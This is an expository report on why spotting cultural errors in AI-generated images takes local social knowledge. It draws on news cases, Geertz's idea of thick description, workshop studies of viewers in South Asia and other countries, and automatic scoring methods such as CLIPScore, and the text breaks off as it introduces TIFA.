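# Why detecting cultural errors in generated images needs thick social knowledge and not only pattern recognition

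## What is a cultural error in a generated image?

A cultural error in a generated image is anything that people of the society shown judge to be wrong, missing or out of place. Government departments, advertisers and neighbourhood groups now make posters and banners with text-to-image models, which are programs that produce pictures from written prompts. Many of these pictures show a particular society's flag, buildings, clothes or festivals. Anyone can spot some cultural errors by comparing the picture with a photograph of the real thing. Other errors are visible only to someone who knows how people in that society behave, and researchers are still studying whether software can find those too.

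In July 2026, volunteers in Kampong Chai Chee, an estate in Singapore, put up a National Day banner that they had made with AI. Online critics noticed what looked like Indonesia's flag, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated National Day banner replaced after inaccuracies spotted* (2026). Both flags are red over white, but Singapore's also has a white crescent and five stars. Marketing-Interactive's *AI-generated National Day banner removed after inaccuracies spark criticism* reported that three of the four flags were wrong and that two of those resembled Indonesia's. It also described distorted figures, malformed hands and a child holding a flagpole with no flag. The local community club replaced the banner the same day. It said that residents had made and paid for the banner, that many of the volunteers were seniors, and that they had not known about the mistakes.

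Only the flags are a cultural error, because a malformed hand is wrong in every country. It is hard to believe that elderly Singaporeans did not know their own flag. More likely, nobody looked closely, so people can miss a mistake even when they know enough to recognize it.

Mistakes like these follow from the way the models work. Developers train a neural network (a program that adjusts its own internal numbers to fit examples) on millions of images, as AIhub's *How AI images are flattening Indigenous cultures* (2025) explains, and the text that accompanies those images links words to visual features. A prompt leaves nearly every visual detail unspecified. It can mention a police officer without mentioning the officer's belt, but a picture that includes the belt has to show it with or without a holster. The model must fill the whole frame, so where the prompt gives no detail, it draws on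 whatever usually appeared together in its training images.

University of Waikato's *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* describes an experiment that shows these defaults. The researchers deliberately kept their prompts open-ended, and repeating a prompt gave near-identical pictures. For "New Zealand in the 1700s", OpenAI's Sora produced a steep forested valley in golden light, with Māori figures arranged like ornaments. The picture had no food plantations and no pā, the fortified Māori settlements, although the researchers had not asked for these to be left out. What is likely in a training set may be unlikely in the place depicted. AIhub reports a starker result of the same process, in which generated pictures of Indigenous Australians had random body markings that mean nothing in any First Nations culture.

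### Physical error and social incoherence

Two Malaysian posters show the main division among cultural errors. The Sun's *Netizens outraged by Brickfields PDRM's AI Merdeka billboard depicting 3 KLCC towers* covered a police billboard that gave Kuala Lumpur's famous pair of towers a third, joined to the others by a bridge. One annoyed commenter asked why the police had not simply taken a picture from Google. Comparing the billboard with a photograph is enough to reveal the error, because the photograph shows only two towers. A mistake of this sort, about the form or presence of a thing, is a physical error.

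The other poster came from the Kedah state fire and rescue department and was meant to promote its staff. The Sun Daily's *Kedah Fire Dept's now-removed AI poster shows firefighter with a gun* (2026) reported that it showed a firefighter holding what appeared to be an assault rifle. Even if the rifle and the firefighter each matched a photograph in every detail, the poster would still be absurd, because firefighters do not go to work with rifles. This error is called social incoherence, in which people, things, behaviour, place or time are well drawn but do not belong together under local norms. Comparing each object with a picture of that object cannot reveal the error, because detecting it requires knowing what a fire crew does and carries.

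A rifle in a firefighter's hands would look strange almost anywhere, but harder cases look strange in one country and ordinary in another. In 2024 the police of Suðurnes, in south-west Iceland, posted a generated picture of a smiling officer fitting a helmet on a child. PetaPixel's *Icelandic Police Vow to Stop Using AI-Generated Imagery* (2024) noted that the officer wore a holster and gun, which Icelandic police do not carry. Some Icelanders did not realise that the picture was AI-generated. In a country with routinely armed police, the gun would look ordinary. It probably appeared because armed officers dominate the training images, though nobody has traced the cause for this picture.

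In 2023, a poster for a kimono market in Japan showed the garment with its right side over its left. Automaton's *Kimono event comes under criticism for AI-generated illustration* (2023) explained that this is how people in Japan dress the dead. A photograph of a real kimono arranged the same way would not show that the poster is correct, because the arrangement is correct for the dead at a funeral but wrong on a living woman advertising a market. To recognise the error, a viewer has to consider the occasion as well as the garment.

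Social incoherence can still involve facts that are easy to write down and look up, such as the kimono rule or the fact that Icelandic police go unarmed. It differs from a physical error in what a record would need to contain. The record would need to describe who does what, where and when, whereas for a physical error it would describe a thing, such as how many towers a building has or which stars are on a flag.

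Errors in clothing and food can be near the border between physical and cultural errors. The Asia Business Daily's *Adobe Photoshop AI Shows Japanese Outfits When Searching for 'Hanbok'* reported a complaint that Photoshop's image generator often returned Japanese-style clothing for "hanbok", the word for traditional Korean dress. Unlike a particular building, a hanbok has no single original to compare an image against, but a costume collection would be enough. In June 2026, Tourism Malaysia took down an AI-made festival video after two days. Viewers had objected to a mirrored national flag, and one complained that the teh tarik, a milky tea, lacked the froth that comes from pulling it by hand, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Tourism Malaysia pulls AI-made Citrawarna 2026 video after backlash* (2026). The missing froth counts as a physical error because a photograph of the drink is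 enough to confirm it, but someone had to know that the froth was worth checking.

Public anger is a poor measure of how wrong a picture is, because many people object to AI pictures whatever they contain. Some critics of the kimono poster wanted a human artist and cared little about the execution. In the Malaysian case, a media-monitoring firm found that 84.62% of negative conversations centred on authenticity and 53.85% raised cultural representation. Those percentages match 11 and 7 out of 13, so the sample may have been tiny. News stories can show that both sorts of error occur but not how often, and they cover funny or insulting mistakes more than slight ones.

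### What makes something a norm

The definition of social incoherence uses the word "norm", which in everyday speech can mean anything from a habit to a law. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm more narrowly, as a rule of behaviour that people prefer to follow if they hold two beliefs. The first, which she calls an empirical expectation, is that enough others in their group follow the rule. The second, which she calls a normative expectation, is that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish a breach. If people lose either belief, their preference to follow the rule weakens.

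Most people carry an umbrella in the rain, but this fails the test because each would do it whatever the neighbours did, and nobody disapproves of a person who prefers to get wet. Closing a kimono with the left side over the right passes because people at a Japanese festival see everyone else do it and know that others would be taken aback if they closed it the other way.

Large collections of photographs contain a good deal of evidence about what people do, but much less about what they approve of, because approval shows mostly in reactions such as a stare, a correction or a joke. A program that has learned only which things appear together could flag a scene as rare but couldn't tell whether it was improper or just unusual. For example, a bride in running shoes is rare, but at many weddings nobody would mind.

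Norms also depend on a reference group, the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the person acting. This group may be a nation, a village, a profession or an age group, so the question "Would this happen in India?" is often too broad to answer.

### Winks, twitches and thick description

The vocabulary for this debate comes from an example about eyelids that the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave in 1968. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz made it famous by retelling it in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973).

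Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of an involuntary twitch and the other to wink at a friend. The two movements are identical and would look the same on camera. But the boy who winks is communicating. He is deliberately sending a particular message to a particular person, using a code they both know, without anyone else noticing. His wink is a single act, because contracting the eyelid on purpose where such a code exists is winking.

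A third boy contracts his eyelid too, perhaps adding a grimace, but he does it to mock the wink and amuse his friends. If they think that he is really winking, or that he has a twitch, the joke fails. If he is unsure of his talent, he may practise at home in front of a mirror, where he is rehearsing and not yet winking or mocking anyone. Geertz also imagines that the original winker was only pretending, so that outsiders would suspect a plot where there was none.

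A thin description of the boy at the mirror says that he is rapidly contracting his right eyelids, which is equally true of all the others. A thick description explains that he is practising a parody of a friend who faked a wink to fool somebody. Geertz held that ethnography, the close study of how a group of people live, consists in producing thick descriptions. Ethnographers study the layered meanings that make a movement a wink. He also found Ryle's phrase "established codes" a little misleading, because it suggested a clerk deciphering messages, while the work seemed to him closer to a literary critic's.

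His own example is more complicated. In the highlands of Morocco in 1912, robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. A local trade pact entitled him to several times the value of his stolen goods. With a friendly sheikh and some armed men, he seized the robbers' flocks, and their tribe rode out ready to fight. When they saw who the "sheep thieves" were, they understood the raid as an opening claim for damages, and after long talks the two sides settled on five hundred sheep. Cohen drove the animals home past a French fort. The French, who had abolished the pact system, saw the same man and sheep that the tribe had seen, but they did not believe his account, jailed him as a spy and took the sheep.

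Geertz calls the difference between a twitch and a wink "unphotographable", which is a real but limited problem for judging pictures by machine. Ryle's camera records only an eyelid, but a picture usually shows more. If it shows a boy alone in front of a mirror, that is some evidence that he is rehearsing. Human viewers, too, infer social meaning from visible surroundings and what they already know. How much of that knowledge a machine can acquire is an open question.

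In 2013 the anthropologist John Jackson defended thin description as a "baseline empiricism" and "the necessary starting point for social investigation", though nowhere near sufficient alone. Ryle had made a similar point when he compared thick description to a many-layered sandwich, with the thinnest description as only the bottom slice. In the Icelandic picture, a viewer must recognise a gun, a police uniform and the Icelandic word for police on the officer's chest before there is anything to interpret. Pattern recognition is therefore part of detecting social incoherence.

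### The claim and its two readings

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied these terms to generated images in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. Thin evaluation checks what a picture visibly depicts, while thick evaluation interprets what it means to the people depicted. From workshops with 37 people in Pakistan, India and Sri Lanka, they concluded that judging whether a landmark or other object was correct took relatively little cultural knowledge and became "almost a form of pattern recognition". Judging whether a scene was coherent required understanding proper behaviour and norms that are "often unstated". This contrast is the source of the claim that detecting cultural errors needs thick social knowledge and not only pattern recognition.

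The claim has a weak version and a strong one, and they need different evidence. The weak version is that matching a picture against references is not enough to detect cultural errors. Proving this only takes pictures that local people reject even though every object in them matches the references. The kimono poster comes close, although viewers found other faults in it. It is still unclear whether reference checks miss a few oddities or most of what local viewers care about.

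Qadri and colleagues want thin and thick evaluation used side by side. They studied how people, not machines, judge images, and they leave it to future work to confirm which aspects of an image suit which method. They do not make the stronger claim that no system trained on patterns could judge social fit, however much data it had.

"Pattern recognition" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means comparing a depicted object, such as a tower, with stored pictures of that object. In the broad sense, it covers everything a program learns from regularities in data, including the text of etiquette guides, novels and arguments on internet forums. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, recognises patterns in the broad sense and may have been trained on text saying that Icelandic police go unarmed. Evidence that narrow matching misses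 cultural errors therefore doesn't show that such a model would miss them.

Both sides can draw on Geertz. He attacked colleagues who thought that describing a culture meant writing out rules, an "ethnographic algorithm", that would let anyone who followed them pass for a native. He argued that a culture is not a body of knowledge in people's heads, just as a Beethoven quartet is not its score or the skill of playing it. This argument is about what culture is, so it supports the strong reading less than it may seem to. A program that detects errors has to return the verdict that participants would return, and simulating their judgement would be enough. It does not have to possess the culture or understand it as a participant does. Geertz also insisted that "culture is public because meaning is". If meanings are found in shared conduct and not in private minds, some of them leave traces from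 which a program could learn.

Cultural knowledge can be public without being recorded, because people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. Much of the skill of telling a fitting scene from an unfitting one may also be tacit, meaning that people show it in their judgements but never fully put it into words. The strong reading requires that this unrecorded knowledge is large and that no amount of data makes up for it. A single system would refute that reading if its judgements of unfamiliar scenes agreed with those of local people about as closely as local people agree with one another.

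## What do people notice when they judge images of their own society?

If a program is to match local people's verdicts, it matters what those people look at and how they decide. The best evidence comes from studies that asked people who knew a country well to discuss generated pictures of it. These studies are small, and they show what people noticed more reliably than how many noticed it.

Rida Qadri of Google led two such studies in South Asia. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. They ran 120 prompts based on the participants' suggestions through image generators, and each participant reviewed the results of four or five prompts. The participants had three main complaints. Some images missed the subject altogether. A request for "Heer Ranjha", a Punjabi folk tale about two lovers,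 produced a man dressed like a monarch and no woman. Other images substituted a more dominant culture. One picture of Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours Bengali, had Hindi text. Many images repeated stereotypes, such as showing Peshawar with dusty streets and rickshaws but none of its old buildings or woodwork.

The participants expected accuracy only where a subject has a standard appearance, such as Indira Gandhi or the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore, or where some element is essential, such as the right equipment in a cricket scene. They knew that "South Asian family" has no standard appearance, yet they found some pictures of families better than others, so they must have been judging by something else.

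### The workshops in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India

To find this out, Qadri and colleagues organised the later workshops. The claim this report tests comes from their conclusion about pattern recognition. Of the 37 participants, fifteen came from India, eleven from Pakistan and eleven from Sri Lanka. Local research partners recruited them and looked for the kinds of variety that matter in each country. Hindus, for example, are a majority in India but a minority in Pakistan.

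Each participant first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a landmark or an event, for example Punjabi women outside a well-known mosque in Lahore. One of the researchers generated the pictures. The participants then looked through their own sets alone and commented on whether each picture was a good representation of their culture. The researchers left "good" and "representation" undefined to see which standards people would apply.

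The participants then attended workshops of about four hours, held in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. They compared their reactions, tried to get better pictures by rewriting their prompts, and discussed the results. The researchers read the transcripts and written comments and sorted what they found into five dimensions: incorrectness, missingness, specificity, coherence and connotation. These categories summarise free conversation and were not options given to the participants. The researchers give no counts for them, so we cannot tell from the workshops whether people complained more about misshapen towers or about misplaced behaviour.

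### Objects that are wrong, absent or too general

Incorrectness concerns one-of-a-kind things. The Lotus Tower in Colombo, the tallest structure in Sri Lanka, has a distinctive form, so a picture of it is either right or wrong. The Sri Lankan participants tried to generate a correct one and could not. Like Kuala Lumpur's third tower, this is a physical error, and comparing the image with a photograph is enough to detect it.

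Missingness is the absence of things that give a place its character. One Sri Lankan noticed that her country's post offices, railway stations and food never appeared, and that the pictures had no beaches although Sri Lanka is an island. Another looked for the naa and bo trees, which have national significance there, and found neither. Such an absence is a fault only in a whole set of pictures, so a program checking one picture at a time could never detect it. Checking whether a picture contains a bo tree takes little cultural knowledge, but somebody has to know to look for one, as with the froth on the Malaysian tea.

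Specificity means showing the right local variety. An Indian participant explained that Marathi saris, from western India, differ a little from others, and that the saris she was shown seemed northern, which she called more "mainstream India". A Pakistani participant thought that the long dresses and hijabs in one picture looked Arab. Judgements like these require a trained eye but perhaps little else, since an outsider who studied a large enough collection of costumes labelled by region could reach the same conclusion about the saris.

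### Scenes that do not hold together

Coherence is the dimension most relevant to the claim, because it covers what the previous section called social incoherence. The participants found three kinds of incoherence in the pictures: mixed signs of different cultures, behaviour that did not fit the place, and combinations of things from different times.

A Sri Lankan participant described a mixture of cultural signs in a picture of the Sinhalese new year, the festival of the country's majority. The people wore Tamil clothes, the lanterns looked Chinese, and he could find no symbol of the festival. Another man in the same workshop gave a family portrait two out of five. The children wore ordinary Sri Lankan clothes, but one also wore a bindi, the mother looked European, and a boy seemed to be in a sari.

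Software could plausibly catch some of these mixtures by recognising each item, linking it to a culture and detecting that the cultures clash. But people in every country wear and use things from elsewhere, and a Pakistani participant complained that the pictures of his country lacked the "Western touch" it has now. A clash therefore only suggests that there may be an error, and deciding which mixtures are normal takes some knowledge of how people in that place live.

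The clearest example of behaviour that does not fit the place came from an Indian woman who saw an image of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh house of worship. She said this was wrong and people never do it in a religious place. Nothing in her complaint concerned how the image was drawn. A generator might easily put boats and gurdwaras together because many gurdwaras stand beside a pool and most photographs of boats include water, though nobody traced the cause in this case. A viewer who saw only a handsome building, water and a boat would find the scene pleasant. Seeing the error requires knowing what sort of place it is and how people there would regard a pleasure trip. Her remark touches on both of the beliefs in Bicchieri's definition of a norm, since it concerns what people do and what they would think of someone who did otherwise.

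The jewellery at the Press Club is less clear-cut. A young Pakistani woman said that she had never seen women wearing jewellery there. Women go to the Press Club to protest, she said, and the women in the picture looked as if they had come for a picnic. Jewellery on Pakistani women is not strange in itself, so the error is that it didn't suit the occasion. It is unclear from her words whether anyone would object to a protester wearing earrings or would just find it unusual, like the bride in running shoes. The workshops used "coherence" to cover both what is improper and what is unlikely, and people looking at a picture do not always separate the two.

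A third participant objected to pictures set at tombs in Pakistan. He said that most people visit such tombs as tourists, but these pictures seemed to show a religious ceremony or somebody preaching. Before he could say that the scene did not belong, he also had to decide whether the crowd around a speaker was a congregation or a group of sightseers with a guide. This is close to the problem of the wink, where the same movement can be several different acts. Two viewers could therefore agree about what happens at tombs and still disagree about the picture.

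The remaining failures of coherence were anachronisms. Participants pointed to outdated clothes, buildings in the style of another period and means of transport that no longer exist. One Indian woman said that a custom of dress her mother had kept was also outdated, and one Pakistani participant said the pictures looked like Pakistan in the 1970s. Every item in such a picture can be genuine, and the same scene would be correct in a history of that decade. It is an error only because viewers assume that a picture shows the present unless the prompt gives another date. A reference book could supply the dates for vehicles and buildings, but customs are harder to date because they go out of use more gradually, and at different speeds in cities and villages.

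### What a picture suggests

Connotation is what a picture suggests about people beyond what it shows. In the Pakistani workshop, a young man observed that everyone in the pictures had a beard. He said many Pakistanis do not, and pointed to another man in the room who had none and to his own small beard. Each bearded man in the pictures was plausible, but it bothered the group that so many beards together matched a Western stereotype of Pakistanis. The same man said, "I don't know what they think of us," when he noticed that a set of pictures had no women in it.

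Part of this complaint is measurable, since a program could compare the share of bearded men in the images with a survey of Pakistani men and find the excess. But the generated men may also have had too many moustaches or too few pairs of glasses, and nobody in the workshop mentioned those. The participants objected to the beards because they knew how foreigners picture their country and were tired of it. A viewer who didn't know the stereotype would have no reason to check beards in particular.

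People can also dislike a picture that contains no mistakes because of what it connotes. One Indian participant associated women in saris with an old-fashioned idea of Indian women, though a great many Indian women wear saris. Workshop participants also disagreed about what they wanted to see instead.

### How much knowledge each judgement takes

Qadri and colleagues arranged these dimensions by how much social knowledge a person needs to judge them. Incorrectness takes the least, while coherence and connotation are towards the high end of the scale. A judge of coherence has to know, for example, which lakes are for boating. Participants drew on clues as small as the jewellery that goes with a particular celebration, the way people sit in a particular room, and the birds that fly over a particular mosque.

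When the researchers asked what was wrong with a picture, people often struggled to explain. Three participants, two Indians and a Sri Lankan, could only say that there was "a vibe", and a Pakistani said that there was "an energy". This is the study's most direct evidence for tacit knowledge, but it is fairly thin, since the paper attributes such phrases to only four of the 37 participants. Participants gave reasons for all their complaints about boats, jewellery and tombs, in one or two plain sentences. They had probably never needed to say that nobody goes boating at a gurdwara, but they had no trouble saying it once they saw a picture of somebody doing so. The workshops therefore produced good examples of norms that people had never stated but could, and only hints of norms that people cannot put into words.

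The scale is an interpretation, since the study did not measure how much knowledge any judgement required. Researchers could test it by showing the same pictures to outsiders and checking whether they fell further behind local people on coherence than on incorrectness. The study included no outsiders or machines. The participants predicted that foreigners would do badly, and one admitted that he would bring his own prejudices to pictures of Africa. They may well be right, but a foreigner who has never seen the Lotus Tower can't judge a picture of it either. One photograph would fix that, whereas it is not obvious what would prepare him to judge a picture of the Press Club. The researchers call their matching of dimensions to methods a hypothesis.

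Who took part also matters. The researchers chose participants for variety, not to represent a population, and do not claim that the findings hold elsewhere. Thirty of the 37 were under 35, and 31 had an undergraduate or postgraduate education. Young graduates are well placed to notice when an image shows clothes their peers no longer wear. The prompts may also have affected the results. Each one placed a group of people at a landmark or an event, which created many opportunities for images of people doing the wrong thing in a famous place, probably more than everyday requests would.

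Even people with deep local knowledge know only part of their own country. When the Pakistani workshop discussed Nauroz, a spring festival, a participant from Skardu in the far north described ten days of celebration and contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. Another northerner knew it as an occasion for music and sports. A woman from Punjab had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi. If a generator had produced a picture of Pakistanis knocking eggs together, she might reasonably have called it incoherent. One person's claim that something is never done is good evidence about the places that person knows.

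### Pictures that are "kind of off"

A British team ran a similar study across more countries. For *Back to the Communities* (2025), Kiden, Peter and colleagues worked in two stages with 59 people from 19 countries. They began with online workshops for 34 people, where they hoped to turn a long list of cultural elements into a standard test. The participants added items that earlier research had overlooked, including gait, hairstyles and tribal marks. But those with expertise in cultural studies warned against any universal test, and the team gave up the plan.

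In these workshops a Swiss woman said that all the pictures were "kind of off" and that she couldn't quite describe why. This sounds like the South Asian participants' "vibe", and Kiden and colleagues treat it as a sign that some of culture escapes measurement. But she also found the pictures unsettling and unnatural, and wondered whether she was biased because she knew a machine had made them. Waxy skin or a vacant stare could produce that feeling in a picture of any country. Her remark may therefore not concern a cultural error at all, which makes it weak evidence of one that nobody can name.

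For the second stage, the team used Google's Gemini to generate 312 pictures, with the same 13 prompts for each of eight countries: Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Groups of about three people judged the pictures of their own country. Each group consisted of a member of the research team and people that member had recruited. Before seeing any pictures on a theme, such as breakfast or a birthday party, the judges wrote down what they expected to see. They then scored each picture on several scales, including coherence, and discussed the results.

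The average scores for coherence and realism fell near the middle of the scale. Kiden and colleagues concluded that the pictures "did not have anything clearly 'wrong'" but did not meet expectations either. The averages would also fall there if some pictures were fine and others plainly bad, and the discussions suggest that many were plainly bad, because judges pointed to specific errors. Irish judges found shamrocks, national flags and leprechaun hats at an ordinary birthday party, as if it were a St Patrick's Day party. Ugandans found grass-thatched huts that did not match the rest of the picture.

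The Irish party is a particularly clear case of incoherence. Every object in it is authentically Irish, so a program that compared the objects with pictures from Ireland would find no errors, but anyone moderately familiar with Irish birthdays would see the mistake. The most common complaint was of the same kind. In five of the eight groups, judges repeatedly said that clothes from their own culture were too heavily patterned or did not suit the wearer's age or the part of the country. Pakistani judges recognised the shalwar kameez, the national dress of tunic and loose trousers, but thought it looked like a theatre costume rather than everyday clothing.

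Lived experience helps people judge pictures of birthdays and protests, but it did not help two French-speaking Swiss recognise a costume from the other side of a language border. A picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed a man in lederhosen, the leather shorts of Bavaria in southern Germany. They gave it four and five out of five for coherence, while the only German-speaking member of the group gave it one. A labelled photograph of Bavarian dress would have been a better guide than their experience. Qadri and colleagues would put this sort of error under specificity, and a machine with many labelled examples may have the advantage in detecting it.

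The scores also support treating connotation separately from coherence. The judges found stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning, but the pictures they found demeaning were not reliably the ones they found incoherent. The Swiss saw stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but were not offended by any, since their country promotes the same idealised image to tourists. The Ugandans judged 60% of theirs demeaning, and one feared that such images would keep tourists away. A stereotype can thus be coherent, and how much it offends people depends on who has been spreading it.

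All of these figures are weak evidence, because each country had so few judges that one person could swing the result, and the researchers scored pictures in their own study. They measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The average across the scales ranged from 0.53 in the Pakistani group to slightly below zero in the Nigerian one. The researchers also suspected that Gemini was reusing parts of recent pictures, which would have made the samples less varied than they appeared.

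### What viewers mention when nobody asks about culture

People in these studies knew they were there to talk about culture. A much larger experiment gives an idea of what viewers mention when they aren't asked about it. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide by Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, who also ran the experiment, sorts the signs of a fake into five categories. Four have little to do with culture: impossible anatomy, an artificial style such as waxy skin, objects that could not function, and violations of physics such as shadows pointing in different directions. The fifth is sociocultural implausibility, which includes breaches of cultural norms and historical inaccuracies. The guide's examples include bathing suits at a funeral, two Japanese businessmen hugging, and Ukrainian soldiers in white shirts that are not commonly part of the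 uniform.

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues asked visitors to a public website to tell generated pictures from real photographs. About 50,000 people took part and left 34,675 comments explaining why they thought a picture was fake. The team used a language model, GPT-3.5, to sort the comments. Anatomy came up in 61% of them and sociocultural implausibility in only 4%.

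The visitors were judging whether pictures were fake, so their answers don't show that viewers hardly care about cultural errors. Anyone who has spotted a sixth finger already knows that the picture is fake and has no reason to check the uniform. There were also few cultural errors to find. The researchers examined 218 of the more convincing pictures themselves and found sociocultural implausibilities in 12, or 5.5%. That category is broader than culture and includes a selfie with a bear and an invented arrest of Donald Trump. All the pictures came from models available in 2024, and the team had picked most of them for their realism from a pool of over 3,000.

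The bigger difficulty is that many visitors were probably judging images of societies they did not know. They came from 165 countries, with the largest numbers from the United States, South Korea, Britain, India and Germany, and the website did not ask about their background. A picture of Ukrainian soldiers would usually have reached someone who did not know what Ukrainian soldiers wear. The researchers, who worked at universities in Illinois and Utrecht, faced the same problem when they counted the errors, so their 5.5% may be too low. They warn in their own guide that people need to know a culture to find such mistakes.

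The guide also shows that ignorance can lead viewers to report errors that aren't there. Some of its entries are generalisations about other countries, such as the observation that Russians do not typically smile at strangers in photographs, but a smiling Russian would not normally be an error. The guide describes such judgements as subjective and advises readers to look things up. It includes a real photograph of a Ukrainian serviceman in 2022 with blue tape around his arm. A careful viewer might well mistake the tape for a generator's error, but Ukrainian troops wore it to tell one another from the Russians.

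## How do automatic checks find a wrong object, a missing landmark or an anachronism?

A program can check a picture only by comparing it with a reference, such as a photograph of the real thing or the words of the prompt. The errors it can detect therefore depend largely on what its developers supplied.

### Comparing a picture with photographs

To compare generated objects with real ones, researchers must first decide which objects to include. *Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) introduced CUBE, a list of about 300,000 dishes, landmarks, garments and works of art from eight countries. The researchers' program started from broad entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and followed links to narrower ones, keeping those with a country attached. For example, "bread" has no country, but it leads to filone, an Italian loaf. GPT-4 then removed entries that did not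 belong and added popular ones that were missing. The researchers turned 1,000 items into prompts for testing text-to-image models.

Each of those prompts asks for a single object. Kannen and colleagues deliberately left out "complex scenes" and relationships between objects, so nothing like the boats at the gurdwara could have come up. They considered the automatic measures of the time inadequate for culture and recruited people in each country to score the pictures. One picture of sushi got full marks for matching its description but the lowest mark for realism, with the comment "The fish looks hard and made of glossy plastic."

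A year later, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the scoring in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*. Their collection, CultDiff, covers 50 landmarks, 50 items of clothing and 50 foods for each of ten countries. For every item, they downloaded five photographs through Bing and generated pictures with three text-to-image models. Three people from each country then looked at generated pictures, each beside three of the photographs, and rated the similarity from 1 to 5, both overall and in details such as the shape of a building or the way a dish was served.

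These models often got single objects wrong. The raters also scored how well each picture matched its description. One model, FLUX, had average scores as low as 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture, 1.55 for South Korean food and 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing. With so few raters, the study found no statistically significant difference between countries that are well represented online and those that are not.

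Bayramli and colleagues used the similarity ratings to train a program, CultDiff-S, that scores similarity by itself. A neural network turns each picture into a vector, a list of numbers that gives the position of a point in space. Training moves the points of matching pictures together and those of other pictures apart. Two photographs of the Flame Towers in Azerbaijan match, while a photograph of the Flame Towers and one of the Empire State Building do not. A generated picture counts as a match for the photographs of its subject if people gave it an average similarity of at least 3. The training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

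L = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × [yᵢ × dᵢ² + (1 − yᵢ) × max(0, m − dᵢ)²]

N is the number of pairs, and dᵢ is the distance between the two points in pair i. For a matching pair, yᵢ is 1, and the pair adds more to the total the further apart its points are. For any other pair, yᵢ is 0, and the pair adds to the total only if its points are closer than a fixed margin, m. The weight wᵢ is 1 for a pair of photographs. For a pair with a generated picture, it is the human rating rescaled to between 0 and 1.

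That last choice means that the lower people rated a picture, the less it counts in training, so the program learns least from the pictures that looked nothing like the real thing. The opposite would seem more useful for a tool meant to find errors.

CultDiff-S scores a new picture by taking the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and that of a real photograph. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On items CultDiff-S had not seen in training, its scores matched human ratings only weakly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.18, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

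The method needs a list of objects, photographs of each and, for the learned version, ratings from people who know the objects. It suits landmarks such as the Kuala Lumpur towers better than dishes or garments, since two good examples of a dish may look different. Scenes are harder still. If a program compared the picture of people boating at a gurdwara with photographs of that gurdwara, the boats would probably lower the score, but so would scaffolding, fog or a large crowd, which aren't mistakes.

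### Recognising where an object comes from

Developers could try relying on what a vision-language model already knows instead of using reference photographs. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tested this knowledge with images of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. Nine models had to give each object's title, culture, period, place of origin and maker from the image alone. A language model then marked their answers against the curators' records. The researchers had already checked its marking against that of human reviewers.

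The models gave the right origin for only 42% to 55% of the objects, and got all five answers right for only 2% to 8%. One model identified an American celery vase as Dutch work from a Delftware pottery. Three models variously called an American butter pat (a small dish for a portion of butter) European, Japanese and Chinese. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models mostly relied on the style an object resembled rather than on who had made it.

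The test is harsh, because potters copy one another and a photograph may not contain the answer. Several of the models were also small, cheap versions of larger systems. The failure matters less for generated pictures than for a museum catalogue, because a generated vase has no real maker, and viewers will take it for Dutch if it looks Dutch.

The results still cast doubt on catching mixtures, like the one in the Sri Lankan new year picture, by linking each item to a culture and looking for clashes. Even the best model in this test got more than a third of the cultures wrong.

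### Comparing a picture with the prompt

Most generated pictures have no suitable set of photographs to be compared with, but they always have a prompt. CLIPScore is a common way to compare a picture with its prompt. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed it in *CLIPScore* to judge captions that programs had written for photographs. Researchers who study image generators instead keep the text fixed and use the score to judge the picture.

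CLIPScore relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a vector and the other does the same with a piece of text. In the version that Hessel and colleagues used, each vector has 512 numbers. Training raised the cosine between each image and its own caption and lowered it for mismatched pairs. An image and a text that often go together on the web therefore end up with vectors that point in similar directions. With c as the text vector and v as the image vector, the score is:

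CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where cos(c, v) = (c · v) / (|c| × |v|)

The product c · v multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors, |c| and |v|, gives the cosine of the angle between them. The formula sets negative cosines to 0. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75.

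Once CLIP is trained, CLIPScore needs no photographs, ratings or questions. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. They also tested whether CLIPScore detects a wrong object by changing one noun in each caption, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle". The true caption scored higher 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

CLIPScore reduces the whole picture to one vector and returns one number, so a low score does not show what is wrong. CLIP is also poor at counting, according to *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), so it could miss a third Petronas Tower in Kuala Lumpur. Hessel and colleagues, who introduced CLIPScore, found it relatively weak on news captions, which take more background knowledge than plain descriptions of a photograph. CLIP learned which words accompany which images, and a picture of a family in front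 of a gurdwara fits "a family at a gurdwara" whether or not the family is on a boat.

### Turning the prompt into questions

Hu and colleagues designed TIFA to give a score that shows where a picture went wrong. It breaks the prompt into questions and has a second model answer them from the picture.

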